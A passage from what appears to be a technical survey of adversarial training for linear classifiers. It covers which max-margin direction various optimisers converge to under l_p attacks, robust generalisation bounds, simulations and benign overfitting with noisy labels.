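which for $r=2$ is the robust support vector machine. (The statement allows $c=\gamma_q$, but the proof needs $c<\gamma_q$, since otherwise the robust loss doesn't tend to zero.)

The proof is the one for gradient descent, with the $\ell_r$ norm measuring the distance travelled and its dual norm measuring the gradient. It shows that $\log L_c$ falls by at least $\Gamma$ per unit of distance. Starting from $w=0$, where $L_c=1$, this gives

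$$\min_i z_i\cdot w(t)-c\|w(t)\|_p\ \ge\ \log\frac{1}{n\,L_c(w(t))}\ \ge\ \Gamma\|w(t)\|_r-\log n.$$

Dividing by $\|w(t)\|_r$ gives a shortfall from $\Gamma$ of at most $\log n/\|w(t)\|_r$. The theorem does not include a rate, but $\|w(t)\|_r$ grows at least as fast as $\log t$, so the shortfall is $O(1/\log t)$.

The algebra that gave the mixed norm for gradient descent also applies here, so the limit minimises $\|w\|_r+\kappa\|w\|_p$ subject to $z_i\cdot w\ge1$, with $\kappa=c/\Gamma$. For $z=(10,1)$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, three step norms give three different paths as the radius grows. The number after each direction is its $\ell_\infty$ margin.

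| Method | Step norm | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | $\ell_1$ | $(1,0)$, 10 | $(1,0)$, 10 | $(1,0)$, 10 |
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $(10,1)$, 9.18 | $(19,1)$, 9.55 | $(1,0)$, 10 |
| Sign descent | $\ell_\infty$ | $(1,1)$, 5.5 | $(1,1)$, 5.5 | $(1,0)$, 10 |

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount. Its limit jumps at $c=1$, where the attack becomes strong enough to cancel the second coordinate.

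The $\ell_2$ part of gradient descent's limit doesn't require small steps, since Feng and Paudice's limit theorem for $\ell_\infty$ attacks allows any constant step size.

### Matching the steps to the attack

Suppose the step norm is the dual of the attack norm, so that $r=p$. Then

$$\min_i\frac{z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p}{\|w\|_p}=(\ell_q\text{ margin of }w)-c.$$

The attack subtracts the same constant from every direction's margin, so it doesn't change which direction has the largest margin. The limit is therefore $u_q$ at every radius below $\gamma_q$, including zero. The usual summary, "the max-margin classifier in the dual of the attack norm", is correct for this method, but the attack does not determine the direction, because standard training with the same optimiser also converges to $u_q$. Gradient descent with $\ell_2$ attacks is one example.

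For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the matching method is coordinate descent, which can be far faster than gradient descent. Feng and Paudice prove that for any $0<c<2$ and any number of steps $T>64/c$, there is a single example on which gradient descent, with any constant step size, still has a robust loss above a constant after $T$ steps. This constant depends only on $c$. They reuse their example with one coordinate of size 2 and $m^2$ coordinates of size $1/m$, setting $m=4T^2$. With large steps, the small weights jump across zero, and together these jumps raise the robust loss more than the change in the first weight lowers it.

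Coordinate descent avoids this problem. If it starts at zero and $c$ isn't extremely close to 2, it changes only the first weight, because the pull on that weight is $2-c$ even under attack and the pull on each small weight is at most $1/(4T^2)$. The direction is exactly $u_\infty$ after one step, and the robust loss then falls like $1/t$ at a speed that doesn't depend on the dimension.

On less extreme data, the attack can still speed up a matched method. The $\ell_p$ length of the weights grows like $\log t/(\gamma_q-c)$, so the bound on the margin gap, $\log n/\|w\|_p$, shrinks to $(\gamma_q-c)/\gamma_q$ times its value under standard training. For a fixed attack radius, this is only a constant-factor gain, as with $\ell_2$ attacks.

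Tsilivis and colleagues found coordinate descent difficult to run at large radii. It also scales poorly to large models because it changes one weight at a time.

Wang and colleagues keep the Euclidean geometry, and therefore the limit $u_{2,q}(c)$, but enlarge the steps as the loss falls. For $1<q\le2$, gradient descent with steps proportional to the inverse of the loss closes the margin gap at the rate $\log n/T$. Adding Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, improves this to $\log n/T^2$. For $2<q<\infty$, the accelerated rate is $\log n/T$. The rates for $q\le2$ match the best known for gradient-based training on clean data, so the logarithmic rates in earlier sections are due to the constant step size rather than the attack. The theorems require the restriction on the radius mentioned earlier and exclude $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

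### Diagonal linear networks

Changing how a model stores its weights can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. A diagonal linear network has two parameter vectors, $a$ and $b$, and classifies $x$ by the sign of

$$w\cdot x,\qquad w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2.$$

It can represent every linear classifier and nothing else. However, gradient descent now acts on $a$ and $b$. If $g_j$ is the pull on $w_j$ (minus the derivative of the loss), then in continuous time $a_j$ changes at the rate $2a_jg_j$ and $b_j$ at the rate $-2b_jg_j$, which gives

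$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=4\,(a_j^2+b_j^2)\,g_j.$$

Weights that are already large therefore move faster. For example, if $z=(10,1)$, there is no attack, and every parameter starts at 0.01, the loss gradient with respect to the first weight is always ten times that with respect to the second. But when the first weight reaches 1, the second is only about 0.0002. Ordinary gradient descent from zero would always keep the second weight at a tenth of the first.

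To describe the limit under attack, Tsilivis and colleagues use a theorem of Lyu and Zhu about homogeneous networks. If the robust loss tends to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of

$$\min_{a,b}\ \tfrac12\big(\|a\|_2^2+\|b\|_2^2\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

For a given weight $w_j$, the objective is smallest when one of $a_j$ and $b_j$ is zero and the other is $\sqrt{|w_j|}$, which contributes $\frac12|w_j|$. The problem is therefore equivalent to minimising $\frac12\|w\|_1$ under the same constraints. (The paper's Proposition 4.8 omits the factor ½ in the main text, which doesn't affect the direction.) For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the solution is $u_\infty$ at every radius, as for coordinate descent.

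But a KKT point need not be a solution. With $z=(10,1)$ and $c<1$, the direction $(0,1)$ also satisfies the KKT conditions, because the gradient with respect to $a_1$ and $b_1$ vanishes when both are zero. Its $\ell_\infty$ margin is 1 instead of 10. In this example, training from equal nonzero parameters doesn't converge to this direction, since the first weight outgrows the second. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that convergence to the true minimum can be proved for all separable data, but they don't prove it.

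### From training margin to robust test error

A large margin on the training examples does not by itself protect new ones. The robust test error is the probability that a new example has a perturbation within the radius that makes the classifier wrong. Proposition 3.2 of Tsilivis and colleagues bounds it when some labelling vector $w^*$ gives every possible example a score of at least 1 even after the worst perturbation. Let $X_\infty$ and $X_2$ be the largest $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms among the $n$ training inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust test error is at most

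$$\frac{2\|w^*\|_1}{\sqrt n}\Big(X_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)}+c\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for the solution of smallest $\ell_1$ norm, and at most

$$\frac{2\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt n}\Big(X_2+c\,d^{\max(1/p-1/2,\,0)}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for the solution of smallest $\ell_2$ norm, which is the limit of gradient descent.

(The printed proposition requires only that $w^*$ give the correct signs. One could then make the bound as small as desired by shrinking $w^*$, so the requirement on the scores, which the proof uses, is essential. The constant 2 comes from the appendix. The main text has ½, which the proof doesn't support.)

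The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. Since $w^*$ meets the constraints on the training set, the learned vector's norm, in the norm that training minimises, is at most that of $w^*$, so only vectors within that limit matter. The attack adds $c$ times the largest $\ell_p$ norm among them. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $p=1$, and the dimension $d$ enters the bound because a vector with $\ell_2$ norm 1 can have an $\ell_1$ norm as large as $\sqrt d$.

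### Sparse and dense data

Whether the $\ell_1$ or the $\ell_2$ solution has the better guarantee depends on how many coordinates of $w^*$ and $x$ are nonzero. Call a vector dense if most of its $d$ entries are of order one, and $k$-sparse if only $k$ are. Up to constants and the common factor $1/\sqrt n$, the main terms under $\ell_\infty$ attacks are:

| Labelling vector $w^*$ | Inputs $x$ | $\ell_1$ solution | $\ell_2$ solution |
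|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d}+cd$ | $d+cd$ |
| $k$-sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d}+ck$ | $\sqrt{kd}+c\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | $k$-sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d}+cd$ | $\sqrt{kd}+cd$ |
| $k$-sparse | $k$-sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d}+ck$ | $k+c\sqrt{kd}$ |

Take a sparse labelling vector with dense inputs. Let every coordinate of $x$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label be the majority vote of the first three. The vector $(1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$ gives every example a score of at least 1, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $c$ removes $3c$. For $c=0.1$, dividing the vector by 0.7 therefore brings the smallest attacked score back to 1. With $d=10{,}000$, the two main terms are

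$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{3}{0.7}\,(4.45+0.1)\approx\frac{39}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt3}{0.7}\,(100+10)\approx\frac{544}{\sqrt n}.$$

The $\ell_1$ solution needs about 150,000 examples to bring the main term down to 10%, and the $\ell_2$ solution needs about 30 million. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to $\log d$ for the $\ell_1$ solution and to $d$ for the $\ell_2$ solution. Most of this difference exists without an attack, because even at $c=0$ the $\ell_2$ bound contains the length of the inputs, $\sqrt d$. The attack adds another term, $c\sqrt d$.

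When both vectors are sparse, the attack causes the gap between the two bounds. They agree up to a logarithm at $c=0$, but the attack adds $c\sqrt{kd}$ to the bound for the $\ell_2$ solution and only $ck$ to the bound for the $\ell_1$ solution.

With a dense labelling vector and sparse inputs, the $\ell_1$ solution has the worse guarantee. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, its clean term is about 45 times as large. A stronger attack can't reverse this, because scores here are at most of order $k$ and an attack of radius $c$ lowers them by about $cd$, so no labelling vector is robust at a radius much above $k/d$. Within that range the attack terms are at most of order $k$, which is too small to change the comparison. Matching the penalty to the attack norm therefore doesn't always give the better guarantee.

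All of these are upper bounds, and a larger bound doesn't prove a larger error. The $\ell_2$ bound also ignores the pull of the attack towards small $\ell_1$ norms. Gradient descent's limit $\hat w$, scaled to have a smallest clean score of 1, minimises $\|w\|_2+\kappa\|w\|_1$ among all vectors with clean scores of at least 1, and $w^*$ is one of those vectors. Hence

$$\|\hat w\|_1\ \le\ \|w^*\|_1+\frac{\|w^*\|_2}{\kappa}.$$

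As $c$ approaches $\gamma_\infty$, $\kappa$ tends to infinity and the $\ell_1$ norm of the $\ell_2$ solution becomes almost as small as that of $w^*$. The advantage of coordinate descent should therefore shrink at large radii.

### Simulations in 512 dimensions

Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and diagonal networks on synthetic data with $d=512$ and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. The inputs and the labelling vector were each dense or sparse, with an average of four nonzero entries in the main sparse settings. For every training set, they estimated $\gamma_\infty$ by running coordinate descent on the clean data, then trained with the perturbation size set to a fraction of it, such as a quarter or a half. The test sets had $512^2$, or about 262,000, examples.

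The reported difference is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, both measured at the training radius. Nearly all runs reached 100% robust training accuracy, so this difference usually equals the robust test error.

- For a labelling vector with four nonzero entries and dense inputs, coordinate descent and diagonal networks beat gradient descent even without an attack. At a quarter of $\gamma_\infty$ their lead was larger.
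- When both were dense, all three methods performed about equally without an attack. Under attack, the methods differed by more than 20 percentage points when training examples were few, with gradient descent the worst.
- With a dense labelling vector and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did not beat gradient descent, as the bound suggests.
- Averaged over the sample sizes, the lead of coordinate descent grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of $\gamma_\infty$, and it faded as the radius approached $\gamma_\infty$.

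A calculation for Gaussian inputs suggests why the gap on dense data is large, which the bound did not predict. For independent coordinates of variance 1, the score $w\cdot x$ has standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and an attack of radius $c$ shifts it by $c\|w\|_1$. A dense Gaussian vector in 512 dimensions has $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2\approx18$, so an attack of radius 0.05 shifts the score by 0.9 standard deviations. Even the labelling vector then gets about 63% of attacked examples wrong. A classifier that uses a single coordinate gives almost no information about the labels, but the attack shifts its score by only 0.05 standard deviations, so it gets only about half of the attacked examples wrong.

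One classifier can therefore lead another by 20 points even when both are useless. Proposition 3.2 also doesn't apply to such data, because some Gaussian inputs always fall close to the boundary of $w^*$. In the dense case, coordinate descent did worse on clean test examples but better on attacked ones at half of $\gamma_\infty$.

One can object that when an attack moves an input across the true boundary, the correct label changes, so the classifier's prediction should change too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) counts only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, and derives the resulting errors of standard and robustly trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data. Under this definition, the labelling vector in the calculation above makes no errors.

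The simulations also stopped well before the limit, and training of the linear models usually ended when the loss reached $10^{-3}$. If this loss is the sum over the examples, the inequality behind Theorem 4.3 guarantees only 62% of the best attacked margin with 64 examples and 50% with 1,024. The simulations therefore compare the methods at a practical stopping point, where their directions may still differ from those in the theorem.

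When trained to recognise handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer had about 4 percentage points higher robust accuracy with sign descent than with gradient descent, but convolutional networks did better with gradient descent.

### The best penalty at each radius

Upper bounds can't determine exactly where one norm starts to outperform another. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the robust test error exactly in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. They assume Gaussian inputs and add an explicit penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$ to the robust loss. The solution then affects the error only through its length, its $\ell_p$ norm and its overlap with the labelling vector, and a small system of equations determines all three. Simulations with $d=1{,}000$ supported the predictions.

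The robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right before the attack but wrong after it. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an $\ell_1$ penalty gives a lower robust error than an $\ell_2$ penalty when examples are scarce and the attack radius is large. The advantage comes from the boundary error. As $n/d$ tends to zero, the boundary error also tends to zero with the $\ell_1$ penalty, but not with the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_3$ penalties. This agrees with the single-coordinate calculation above.

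With as many examples as dimensions, the best penalty order $r$ falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the radius grows. Gradient descent on the robust loss makes a similar transition without any penalty, since its mixed norm gives more weight to the $\ell_1$ part at larger radii. The resemblance is only qualitative, because Vilucchio and colleagues choose the best $\lambda$ for each penalty, whereas training to convergence corresponds to $\lambda$ tending to zero. Nobody appears to have shown that the mixture gradient descent produces is close to the best one.

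### When the labels contain errors

If some training labels are wrong, a classifier that fits every example also fits the errors. Benign overfitting is the case where this does little harm on new data. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, published at a conference in 2023, show that it can occur under adversarial training. In their data model, the true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

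$$x=y\mu+\xi,$$

where the coordinates of the noise $\xi$ are independent with light (sub-Gaussian) tails, and the observed label differs from $y$ with probability at most $\eta$.

In a high-dimensional space the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A classifier can therefore fit a wrongly labelled example by using that example's own noise direction, which hardly affects the scores of new inputs. The proof requires, up to constants and with high probability over the data, that

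- the dimension $d$ exceeds both $n\|\mu\|_2^2$ and $n^2\log n$,
- $\|\mu\|_2^2$ exceeds both $\log n$ and $c\|\mu\|_p$,
- $\eta$ is below a small constant, and $c$ is below both $\gamma_q$ and a constant.

Gradient descent starts at zero with small steps. After infinitely many of them, the robust test error is at most

$$\eta+\exp\left(-C_1\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2-4c\|\mu\|_p}{(C_2+c)\sqrt d}-c\,D\right)^2\right),\qquad D=\begin{cases}1&\text{for } 1\le q\le2,\\ d^{\,1/p-1/2}&\text{for } 2<q<\infty,\end{cases}$$

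where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The fraction measures how far the class centres lie from the boundary, and $cD$ is the most that an attack can take off the score of a unit-length classifier. For $d=10{,}000$, $D$ is 1 for $\ell_2$ attacks and 10 for $\ell_4$ attacks, and it approaches 100 as $q$ grows.

For $q\le2$, the bound tends to $\eta$ as the dimension grows if $\|\mu\|_2$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$. The first condition on the dimension prevents $\|\mu\|_2$ from growing faster than $\sqrt d$. For $q>2$, the radius must also shrink. Chen and colleagues state that $c$ of order $\|\mu\|_2/d^{1/p}$ is sufficient, but the bound allows a larger $c$, up to a small constant times $\|\mu\|_2^2/d^{1/p}$.

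Their theorem excludes $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the dimension matters most. They also adapt the step-size condition from Li and colleagues, whose curvature argument has a gap for $2<q<\infty$, so that part of the result may need the same repair.

At a finite time $t$, the bound subtracts another term of order $\|\mu\|_2\log n/\log t$ inside the square. For $d=10^6$, $\|\mu\|_2=63$ and $n=250$, with all constants set to 1, this term exceeds the class separation until about $10^{38}$ steps. The guarantee therefore describes the limit classifier much better than it describes any classifier one could train this way. In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that overfitting is harmful when the data violate their assumptions.

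*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) weakens those assumptions for standard training. It proves benign overfitting of the $\ell_2$ max-margin classifier for a much wider range of data, including data with wrong labels. Its results on clean test error also apply to $\ell_2$ adversarial training, which converges to the same classifier, $u_2$. The paper doesn't bound the robust error, and adversarial training with other attack norms converges to a different classifier.

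*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the analysis of Chen and colleagues to a type of neural network for images. It also cites a contrasting result by Hao and Zhang (2024) that overfitting in noisy linear regression makes estimators more sensitive to small input changes, which raises adversarial error.
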